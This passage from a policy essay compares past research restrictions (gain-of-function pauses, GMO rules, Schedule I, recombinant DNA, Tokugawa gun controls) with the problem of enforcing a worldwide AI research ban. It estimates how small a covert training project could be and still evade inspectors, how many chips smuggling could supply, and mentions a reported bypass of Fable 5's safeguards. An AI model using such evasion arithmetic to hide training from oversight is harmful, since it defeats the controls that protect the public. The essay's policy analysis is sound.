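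The rules' supporters hoped for fewer thefts and attacks. Laboratories filed 727 reports of losses and releases between 2004 and 2010, and none involved a theft. Only one agent was confirmed lost in 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a shipping company had destroyed it. These figures are reassuring, but there are no comparable records from before the rules. Seven years without a theft are also consistent, at the 95% level, with an underlying rate as high as one theft every 28 months. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the letters came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who was authorized to handle it.

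### The pause on gain-of-function funding, 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In 2011, laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands caused an outcry by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets.

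In 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention accidentally exposed staff to anthrax and sent a deadly flu virus to a laboratory that had asked for a mild one. On October 17 of that year, the U.S. Government stopped new funding for gain-of-function projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause the respiratory diseases MERS and SARS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, gave the accidents as its reason in *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014). None of the accidents had happened in a gain-of-function experiment, so the pause did not apply to the kind of work that had led to them.

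NIH first identified 18 affected projects at 14 institutions. The final count was 21, and NIH let ten of them continue as exceptions, according to *A Federal Ban on Making Lethal Viruses Is Lifted*, a press report from the end of the pause. The ten concerned flu or MERS (Newser, *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*). Agencies were supposed to grant an exception only if the research was urgently necessary to protect public health or national security, so if NIH applied that test strictly, nearly half of the projects it had stopped were urgent.

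The U.S. funding pause affected MERS research partly because the rule covered work that made the virus more harmful to mammals, including mice. Ordinary mice do not catch MERS, so scientists who wanted a small animal for testing drugs and vaccines tried to adapt the virus to mice. An adapted virus fell under the rule because it was more harmful to mice, though it may be no more dangerous to people. GBH's *Scientists fight for superbug research as U.S. pauses funding* (2014) quotes Matthew Frieman, who studied MERS at the University of Maryland, calling it "potentially the worst time" for a pause, since a dozen more people had caught the disease in the preceding weeks.

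The pause caused a similar difficulty for vaccine researchers. Manufacturers need flu strains that grow well in eggs or cultured cells, but a change that helps a virus grow may also make it more harmful. Researchers could not avoid the pause by choosing a milder strain, because it applied to every influenza virus.

Officials also stopped work the rule was not meant to cover. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said NIH had ordered her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses. In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) said surveillance should continue unless researchers altered the viruses to make them more dangerous.

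The review was planned to take 12 months, according to the same document. The pause lasted 38 months, until NIH announced its end on December 19, 2017, in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The remaining projects still had to pass a new review. By then some of the studies were out of date, according to Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research*.

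These figures count projects and have no comparison group, so they do not show what the 21 projects would have discovered or how many scientists decided not to propose similar ones. The benefit of the pause is just as uncertain. It gave officials time to write the new review rules, but nobody measured whether it made a pandemic less likely. Burki, reporting on the end of the pause, found scientists still split over the benefits and risks of the experiments.

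### The order of May 2025 and the new policy

On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to suspend work that might qualify until the White House had written a better policy. *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (Axios, 2025) reported that he also implied such research might have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Universities had been preparing for a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on May 6, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

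The 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. The new order covered any infectious agent or toxin, if the research could have significant consequences for society and led to any of seven outcomes. One of these outcomes is resistance to a useful drug, which started a dispute over tuberculosis. In July 2025, the press reported that NIH had flagged about 40 projects for possible suspension. NIH staff had reportedly thought tuberculosis studies could continue, but senior officials put them on the list.

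Tuberculosis researchers deliberately grow drug-resistant bacteria because it is one of the best ways to find out how a drug works. In 2005, scientists identified the target of bedaquiline, now an important tuberculosis drug, by growing bacteria that survived it and looking for the mutated gene. The officials had reason to worry, since tuberculosis spreads through the air and kills more than a million people a year. But a strain that resists one experimental drug is usually still treatable with others, and resistant strains arise in patients all the time. A sensible rule would depend on whether the experiment creates a strain worse than those already circulating.

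Trump gave the White House 120 days to write the new policy. It missed the deadline, which disappointed both people who wanted strict limits and those waiting to resume work. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, 2026, 441 days after the order, and the White House released it eight days later. It keeps the seven outcomes, with small changes, and sorts research into two classes:

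- Dangerous gain-of-function research seeks or achieves one of the outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, and could seriously harm society. Agencies may not fund it.
- Potential dangerous gain-of-function research could lead to one of the outcomes and to similar harm. Agencies may fund it if a new independent body has reviewed it and the researchers have changed the experiments so that they stay out of the first class.

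The policy expressly allows developing medical products against biological weapons. It also allows purely computational work, unless it involves an institution or country the government distrusts. The policy counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous research.

Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of pathogens with a risk-based approach. This reduces the amount of dangerous research that the rules miss, because the next dangerous virus may not be on the list. But a microbiologist could check a list in a minute, and now has to judge whether experts would expect a bad outcome with "non-trivial likelihood".

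Everyone who applies for federal money for life-sciences research must state in writing whether the project falls into either class. Writing the statement takes little time. NIH receives more than 50,000 research grant applications a year, and at an hour each, the statements would take about 28 years of full-time work, spread across the country. The penalties are likely to matter more. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous research can lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. One who reports a harmless project has to write a risk assessment and wait for a review that should take 90 days. Cautious scientists will therefore report projects unnecessarily or choose another organism.

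In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy the first explicit prohibition on research of this kind, but it applies only to federal funding. Companies that take no federal money are "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and banning their work would require a new law.

The suspension from 2025 was still in force in early October 2026. It ends only when agencies have issued their own guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the reviews, so a halt that Trump expected to last about four months will probably last at least twenty. It is too early for a study like Furman's, and with about 40 projects spread over many diseases, a good one may never be possible.

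### Gene-edited crops in Europe

A 2001 European Union directive defines a genetically modified organism (GMO) as one whose genetic material people have altered in a way that does not occur naturally. Planting a GMO in a field or selling it requires approval, which can take years and cost millions of euros. The directive exempts plants bred by mutagenesis, which at the time meant using radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keeping the useful ones.

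Gene editing, which became easy with the invention of CRISPR in 2012, can make a single chosen change to a plant's DNA. Some breeders argued that this was also mutagenesis. In July 2018, in a case brought by a French farmers' union, the European Court of Justice ruled that the exemption for mutagenesis applied only to methods with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore needed full approval even if they had only one small mutation that could have arisen naturally, while plants with thousands of random mutations from radiation did not.

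The ruling put few limits on laboratory research, but plant scientists need field trials to find out whether a crop works. Euroseeds, the seed industry's association, later surveyed 62 plant-breeding companies. About 40% of the small and medium-sized firms and a third of the large ones said they had stopped or reduced their work on the new techniques after the ruling. Some had redirected their projects to markets outside Europe.

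This is weak evidence, because the association was lobbying for looser rules and the survey had no comparison group. Even before the ruling, Europe had far fewer patents on CRISPR in agriculture than China or the United States, and applications for field trials of GMOs had been falling for years. A better study would compare Europe's share of CRISPR research in plants with its share in medicine, before and after 2018.

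Supporters of the directive say that it gives consumers a choice, and it does for people who want to avoid GMOs, provided the labels are right. But inspectors often cannot tell a small edit from a natural mutation, so they cannot reliably check an imported crop that its seller has not declared as gene-edited. Supporters also say that the directive protects health and the environment, but nobody has measured any harm prevented by requiring approval for gene-edited plants.

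In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new rules for gene-edited plants, and the formal approvals continued into 2026. Plants with a limited number of changes that could also have come from nature or ordinary breeding will be exempt from most GMO rules. The European Commission's original proposal set the limit at 20. Labels will appear on seed packets but not on food. Plants edited to tolerate herbicides do not qualify for the exemption, and plants with larger changes remain GMOs. The rules will not apply until two years after they enter into force, so breeders will have waited about ten years for legislators to correct a definition from 2001.

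### Psychedelics and Schedule I

American law reserves Schedule I for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. LSD and psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, have been in Schedule I since 1970, and a 1971 United Nations convention set up similar controls worldwide. Scientists may study these drugs, but they need special licences, secure storage and an approved supplier.

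David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols argued in *Effects of Schedule I Drug Laws on Neuroscience Research and Treatment Innovation* (2013) that Schedule I controls had held back research on the brain and on treatments for decades. They added that a drug stays in Schedule I because nobody has shown that it has a medical use, which is hard to do while it is in Schedule I. Trial drugs could also be very expensive. The British psychiatrist James Rucker wrote in 2015 that the only manufacturer of psilocybin for trials had quoted £100,000 for 50 doses, or £2,000 each.

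Their paper argues from history and has no comparison group. Psychiatrists had given psychedelics to tens of thousands of patients by the mid-1960s, and such research had nearly vanished by the late 1970s. But in 1962 Congress began to require proof that drugs work, which is hard to get when patients can easily tell whether they were given the drug. The Swiss company Sandoz stopped supplying LSD and psilocybin in 1965, five years before Schedule I existed. Research also revived from the late 1990s under the same law, once private donors would pay for it. So the schedule probably lengthened the gap, but it did not cause all of it.

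Governments justify the schedule as a way to reduce drug abuse. Even if it does, strict controls on laboratories may not contribute, since Nutt and his colleagues saw little reason to think that recreational users got their drugs from scientists.

### Wording, paperwork and avoidance

| Restriction | Main sources of spillover | Evidence of the intended benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Stem-cell funding limit | Uncertainty, separate laboratories | None on embryos saved |
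| Select-agent rules | Security costs, paperwork, avoidance | No reported thefts in 2004–2010, but no earlier records |
| Gain-of-function pause, 2014 | Wording | None on accidents prevented |
| Gain-of-function order, 2025 | Wording, and perhaps avoidance | None yet |
| European GMO law | Wording, cost of approval | None on harm prevented |
| Schedule I | Licences, cost of supplies, stigma | None for the controls on research |

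Spillover is easiest to find and correct when it comes from a rule's wording covering research it wasn't meant to stop. It is easy to find because a scientist receives a letter about a specific project and can complain. NIH could then release the ten flu and MERS projects one at a time without changing the rule. European judges could not make similar exceptions for gene-edited plants, so the correction had to wait for legislators to change the law.

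Exceptions do less to reduce paperwork, since somebody has to apply for them. Berger and colleagues point out that the burden of a review system comes from every harmless proposal that reviewers read, as well as the few they restrict. Money does help, because a rich university can hire a compliance officer or build a second laboratory. This is probably why the leading American universities recovered from the stem-cell limit sooner than the rest. A licensing scheme for AI research would favour large companies over university groups in the same way.

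Avoidance is the hardest to measure because nobody records the grant applications that scientists decide not to write. Counts of suspended projects omit it, so the figures of 21 and 40 probably underestimate the spillover. Furman's method can detect avoidance because it compares whole fields, but it cannot separate avoidance from the other causes. The sharp fall in 2001 suggests that vague or delayed rules make avoidance worse. The MIRI draft agreement would have this problem if its Research Controls division took months to tell researchers whether their work was legal.

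The lack of evidence for benefits is only weak evidence that the limits failed. If a rule halved a yearly 0.2% risk of a pandemic from a laboratory, it would prevent one pandemic in a thousand years on average, and no study of the first decade could detect this. The rule could still be worth delaying many experiments. But the same argument could be made for a rule that did nothing, so anyone who uses it needs another reason to think the rule works, such as an account of how the accident would happen and which step the rule blocks.

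Most of these restrictions also left scientists a legal way to continue. Americans who wanted to study new stem-cell lines could find a donor to fund the work or a colleague in Israel or Britain, and the field recovered largely because they did. A worldwide ban on AI research would deliberately close those routes, because its supporters would see such a recovery as leakage. Harmless projects banned by mistake would then have no legal way to continue, and the losses could last as long as the ban.

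## What it takes to enforce a broad ban

A worldwide ban on AI research could close the routes that helped American stem-cell science recover, but only if inspectors could find the people using them. The powers inspectors would need depend mainly on how small and cheap the forbidden work can be. A project that needs a building full of chips and hundreds of engineers is hard to hide. But if three people with a gaming computer could do the same work, a government would have to watch many innocent people to be sure of stopping them.

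### Counting the researchers

The MIRI draft agreement restricts research as well as chips, so enforcing it means keeping track of researchers. To estimate how many there are, Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named for six leading models and got 2,708, with lists ranging from 168 people for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5. Some companies, including Anthropic and xAI, don't publish such lists, so Scher's group estimated a total of about 5,000 for all the top AI companies.

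| Group | Estimated number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to develop a frontier model with a huge budget | Under 150 | A 2025 interview with David Luan of Amazon |
| Researchers at top AI companies | 5,000 | Contributor lists, rounded up |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 | Attendance estimate |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | 1 million | Staff numbers at ten companies |
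| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 8 million users of a site for sharing models, 4.8 million students of one online course |

The hardware figure is much too high as a count of people worth watching. Over half of it is the entire staff of Samsung and Huawei, many of whom make or sell phones and other products. Scher and colleagues think there may be only a few thousand crucial hardware researchers. They also suggest monitoring the companies instead of the employees, since a few rogue engineers could not build a chip factory.

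The figure of 5,000 may be too low for a ban on discoveries. Eight people wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, and the next important idea could come from a student who has never worked for a leading company. To cover such people, a government would have to start with the 70,000 conference-goers and add new graduates every year.

Governments can vet that many people, since about four million Americans already hold security clearances. But those people applied for their clearances and can escape most of the scrutiny by changing jobs. Under the draft, people would still be tracked after they stopped working on restricted topics.

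### Interviews, informers and inspections

Under Article IX of the draft, each government would assign an agency to get to know researchers in fields close to the restricted ones, tell them the limits and punish those who cross them. The agency would also run a secure channel for anyone who accidentally makes a forbidden discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, and the researcher's own government could observe. Inspectors could monitor where researchers work, and the two countries could place permanent auditors in high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

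An American who had left Google to teach mathematics might therefore have to answer questions from Chinese officials. Interviews also produce false alarms. If interviewers wrongly suspected one innocent person in a hundred, they would suspect 50 of the 5,000 company researchers and 700 of the 70,000 conference-goers.

Scher and colleagues suggest rewards as well as penalties. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful work. Paying 5,000 AI researchers $500,000 a year each to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, far less than the large AI companies spend on chips. The penalties might have to be severe, and Scher and colleagues say governments may wish to consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

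Article X protects whistleblowers, including contractors, suppliers and relatives who help them. It cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would silence them, and members must offer them asylum and safe travel. This is probably the draft's best tool against large secret projects. If each participant independently has a 1% chance of informing in any year, the chance that somebody informs within three years is about 95% for a project of 100 people and about 14% for a project of five. Independence is an optimistic assumption for a dictatorship, where fear can keep everyone quiet at once. The Soviet Union hid a large biological weapons programme for well over a decade.

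Members would also monitor one another with spy satellites and other intelligence, which they would promise not to obstruct. If they found evidence of a secret site, they could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, and meanwhile officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host could not remove 10,000 chips unnoticed in a day, though it could delete files.

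Under this procedure, a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes these inspections harder to block, since stopping one takes a three-quarters majority of its council, but no member has ever requested one. In practice, the two countries would have to rely on their own spies and on the threat of leaving the agreement.

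### Sanctions and disruption

Inspectors can expose a secret project, but they cannot stop a government that goes ahead openly. The draft relies first on withholding chips and chipmaking equipment from such a government, then on diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans. If these fail, countries could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project. Scher and colleagues compare the danger of one country outside the agreement building superintelligence to that of a mass nuclear exchange, so they evidently have forceful measures in mind. Members would first go through a dispute-settlement process meant to prevent unnecessary action.

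Sanctions also have a large spillover, since they make a whole population poorer to influence a few officials. Physical attacks are more precise but can backfire. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in "Revisiting Osirak" (2011) that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and more determined weapons programme. A country that lost a data centre to a missile might likewise build the next one underground.

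The threat of disruption is most credible against a weak country with one large data centre. It is much less credible against the United States or China, because both have nuclear weapons. It is useless against a project small enough to fit in an office, because foreign governments would not know where the project was.

### The police-state objection

In 2023 two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett, argued that a lasting ban would endanger freedom. Belrose, in "AI Pause Will Likely Backfire", feared that enforcing it would take a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Barnett, in "The possibility of an indefinite AI pause", did not accuse supporters of wanting a police state. He thought that an indefinite ban would probably fail without a worldwide one. Their reasoning is roughly this:

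1. The computing power needed for dangerous AI keeps falling.
2. Eventually people will be able to build it with ordinary computers.
3. One success anywhere could be a catastrophe, so the ban has to stop everyone.
4. To stop everyone, governments have to watch everyone.
5. A government that can watch everyone can also suppress opposition, perhaps for good.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom had already described what the fourth step might involve. He imagined a world where anybody could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. To survive, such a world might need what he called a high-tech panopticon. Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, software would analyse the recordings, and officers would intervene if someone seemed to be building a bomb. He acknowledged that such a system could help a tyrant.

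He also distinguished two powers that the objection treats as one: preventive policing, which stops individuals from doing harm, and global governance, which stops states from acting against the common interest. If only governments and the richest companies can build a dangerous system, the world needs global governance and much less preventive policing. A treaty between a few governments, with inspectors in a few hundred buildings, does not require anyone to wear a camera.

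Scher and colleagues reply similarly. They admit that governments could abuse central data centres, monitored training runs and lists of researchers, but they think the present course is far more dangerous to freedom, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. They also point out that the United States already inspects nuclear plants and keeps inspectors in slaughterhouses. To limit abuse, they suggest shared international control, narrow legal powers and transparency.

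The comparison with slaughterhouses is fair as long as inspectors are watching industrial sites. The argument about concentrated power is weaker. It shows a ban may be better than an unregulated race, but licensing or public ownership might also prevent ten people from controlling everything. The draft itself concentrates power in the two governments that could veto most important decisions. It also allows lighter monitoring of military and intelligence data centres, the ones a would-be dictator would most like to use.

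The claim that monitoring data centres does not mean monitoring citizens depends on how much computation a dangerous system needs. The figures below assume, as the draft does, that a secret project has a year to finish and runs its chips at half their top speed.

| FLOPs needed | H100s needed to finish in a year | Where inspectors would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 32,000 | The largest data centres |
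| 10<sup>26</sup> | 3,200 | Ordinary AI data centres |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 320 | Universities and medium-sized companies |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 32 | Any office with four AI servers |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 3 | Any room with ten gaming cards |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | One third of a chip | Homes with a good gaming computer |

Inspectors could probably find 10,000 chips but might well miss 100, so the reply is convincing above roughly 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, doubtful around 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and fails below about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, where governments would have to search ordinary offices or know who owns every powerful processor. At 10<sup>22</sup> they would have to monitor people's homes, and Barnett would be right. A group that took three years would need only a third as many chips, so the limits are somewhat higher.

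If a dangerous system would take 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs to train today and training methods improved threefold each year, the compute required would fall to the level at which the reply fails in about five years, or two and a half if they improved tenfold. The draft's research ban is meant to prevent these improvements, and supervising several thousand researchers is reasonable if it works. If it only slows progress, governments will still have to choose between monitoring homes and abandoning the ban.

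Monitoring inside large data centres could also become more intrusive. An inspector can distinguish training a new model from running an old one without reading what customers type. But if existing models can do useful AI research, somebody has to check what people ask them to do. Scher and colleagues wrote that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough for this to matter, and warned that the checks would become harder, or even impossible, as models improved. Models have improved a good deal since then, so a ban that began now would probably involve reading more private conversations than the one they drafted.

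A police state might not preserve a ban on powerful AI for long. The officials enforcing it would have the best opportunity to build the technology themselves, and nobody outside the government could check on them. An ordinary law that most people support may last longer, at least while the forbidden work is expensive enough to notice.

### Research abroad and smuggled chips

Some of the dangerous work would move to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the leading American models in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates cover only the time needed to match today's leading models, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to reach superintelligence from there.

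Researchers who emigrate can take their knowledge with them, but not a data centre. A country outside the coalition would have trouble getting enough chips as long as dangerous training needs tens of thousands of them. Its companies could still rent chips in member countries under supervision, but the coalition could cut off that access too.

American prosecutors have documented chips crossing borders despite a ban on selling them. In August 2025 they charged two people in California with sending tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. In December, on the day President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In the 2026 indictment, prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips were diverted, but they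 still have to prove it.

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 chips, which could reach the draft's prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs in under three days. A buyer with $2.5 billion could get as many as 80,000, enough to complete a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs in about five months. Complete servers cost more than the chips inside them, so in practice these sums would buy fewer chips.

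Court cases show only the smuggling that investigators discovered. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, but gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

These figures probably overstate how much would leak under a worldwide ban that included China. A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips today can use them without fear of its own government. Under the draft, it would have to hide the building, the electricity use and the staff from Chinese police as well as American spies. But scarcity would raise the price of untracked chips and make smuggling them more profitable. A small leak also does more harm under a ban on superintelligence than under export controls, which are useful even if they only keep a rival behind.

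### Firms that stop more than the law requires

Enforcement also changes the behaviour of people who want to obey the law. Firms over-comply when they stop more than a rule demands, usually because they cannot tell which activities are forbidden or fear the penalty for a mistake. Scientists who avoid studying a regulated pathogen do much the same.

A recent case concerned two AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. According to the German broadcaster DW, Fable was on general sale, while Mythos, the same model with some safeguards removed, went mostly to vetted organisations. Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States,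 including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the shutdown and a US official's confirmation that the department had sent the letter.

Americans lost access because Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as University of Minnesota law professor Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Businesses that had built the models into their own software faced problems too. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned them to check whether foreign employees or contractors might reach a restricted model indirectly, and whether automatic systems passed requests to one.

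The law may have required even less than the letter did. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting a model, since the user never sees its weights, the numbers that make it work. American officials had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. If the essay is right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving most of its foreign customers too. But a company that gets such a letter on a Friday evening usually has to respond before a court can rule.

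This caution is rational because American law allows a civil fine of more than $370,000 for an export violation. A company that charges subscribers $20 a month would lose money on average if more than about one in 18,500 led to such a fine each month. It would then do better to turn everyone away until it could identify the subscribers likely to lead to fines.

On June 26 the government eased the rule for Mythos. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* quotes a letter that let listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos without a licence. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic promised to address the security risks, and that the company planned to restore access the next day. Customers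 went without Fable for almost three weeks. They could still use Anthropic's older models, so most of them probably lost mainly convenience.

The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. The government had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could find too. If Sacks was right, nationality was a poor test, because an American criminal could have used the same method. In that case, the general shutdown stopped some dangerous use that the order would have missed.

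OpenAI, a competitor, also became more cautious, first releasing its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration had approved. Ghaffary and Eastland attribute this to government pressure, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government had requested the limited release.

The Fable order relied on the deemed-export rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as sending it abroad. Scher and colleagues list the same rule among existing laws that a government could use to contain AI research. If one did, universities and cloud companies would face Anthropic's problem, but with vaguer limits. A laboratory that could not tell whether a new training method was legal might exclude its foreign students from the project or cancel it.

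Governments could reduce over-compliance by giving firms time to adapt, answering questions quickly and punishing only deliberate violations. Each measure would also give dishonest firms more room to delay or feign ignorance. Companies could avoid shutting out everyone if they knew who their users were, but they would have to check the identity of every person who uses an AI model.

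## Prohibitions that were abandoned

The US government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. Broader bans usually last for years or decades. Governments drop them because they fail, because they have worked and are no longer needed, or because of events that have little to do with the danger. Examples include bans on guns in Japan, gene splicing, encryption, supersonic flight and nuclear power, although the Japanese ban barely existed and one of the nuclear bans is still in force.

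### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is probably the most famous example of a society giving up a powerful technology. Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, told the story in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). According to Kirkus Reviews' summary, the gun had beaten the sword in Japan by 1575, but after 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years. Perrin concluded that people can reverse technological progress if they want to. He also said Japan proved that an economy without growth could be prosperous and civilised. Watt (1979), in *A Giant Step Back*, enjoyed the story but could not see that it proved this at all.

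In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was uniting Japan after more than a century of civil war, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1867, feared disloyal lords and armed bandits, so they controlled who could make, buy and use guns. They put the gunsmiths of Nagahama under a magistrate and paid them whether or not they made any guns, so that they wouldn't need to sell guns secretly. Scher and colleagues similarly suggest paying AI researchers to do other work.

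In practice, these controls were much narrower than a ban. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) draws on Japanese historians who have rejected Perrin's account since the 1980s. They found that Hideyoshi mainly wanted to stop peasants from carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class. They also found that villagers kept guns to hunt and to protect crops from boar and deer. In 1745 the 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns while the warriors had 200. Modern estimates of the number of guns nationwide range from 150,000 to 200,000.

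Warriors kept their guns too. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, argues that a gun could be a farm tool or a mark of rank, depending on who owned it. The shoguns added a ritual salvo to their New Year ceremonies, and schools of marksmanship wrote more than 200 scrolls on their craft, which shows that samurai did not simply despise guns. They may still have valued guns less than swords, and the blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, suggests that this made guns easier to regulate.

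The controls also harmed people who posed no threat. Villagers had to wait for permission to replace a broken gun, and some bought unregistered ones instead. The number of gunsmiths in Sakai fell from a peak of 82 to about 20 by 1715. The Japanese had known of flintlocks, a newer kind of gun, since 1643, but used them only as diplomatic gifts and objects of study.

Foreign rivalry eventually made the controls a liability. After Commodore Perry arrived with American warships in 1853, the shogunate and the domains hurried to buy modern weapons, and the shogunate fell within 15 years. Enomoto traces Japan's strict modern gun laws to the Allied occupation after the Second World War rather than to these earlier controls. The occupying forces made the Japanese government collect weapons from civilians and then, in 1946, prohibit most private ownership.

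It is hard to say whether the Tokugawa gun controls kept the peace, because the peace also reduced the demand for guns. Enomoto attributes the peace partly to an informal understanding that lords and villagers would not shoot at each other. The episode is evidence about licensing a technology for particular uses, but it is little evidence about whether a country can renounce one.

### Recombinant DNA

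In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to give *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in a cell.

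The request did not restrict most gene splicing. It asked scientists only to think carefully before putting other animal DNA into bacteria. It had no legal force, but scientists seem to have respected it.

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. They matched the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. NIH turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976 and made its grants conditional on following them.

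The rules held back a lot of work that turned out to be safe. Cancer researchers who wanted to copy genes from tumour viruses needed a maximum-containment laboratory, and hardly any existed. In 1978 Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard flew to Porton Down, a British military research centre, to work on the human insulin gene under the required conditions, but their samples were contaminated and they copied the rat gene instead. Genentech, then a new company, and its partners avoided the strictest rules by assembling the insulin gene from chemicals, because the guidelines were less strict for synthetic DNA. They made human insulin that summer. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard is, went further than NIH and halted the riskier experiments for about seven months.

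NIH loosened the guidelines mainly because evidence accumulated that the danger had been overestimated. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. NIH scientists led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin then tested a near-worst case in a maximum-containment laboratory. They put the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH relaxed the rules at the start of 1979, and again in 1980 and 1982, until most ordinary experiments needed only simple precautions.

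The rules were also relaxed because biologists were impatient and companies had begun to invest. The evidence at the time came from one strain and one mouse virus, a narrow basis for relaxing rules on a whole field. Better evidence came later, after thousands of laboratories had spliced genes for years without causing an outbreak that anyone could trace to the technique.

The pause gave scientists time to write rules before the work spread, and they lifted it once the rules were ready. It did not restrain governments that wanted dangerous organisms. Former Soviet scientists later described a secret programme to make plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, the kind of experiment Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to defer.

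### Encryption

During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence from the State Department to export it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want foreigners to use codes that the agency could not break. The rule covered software, source code and technical help as well as machines. Americans could still use any encryption at home.

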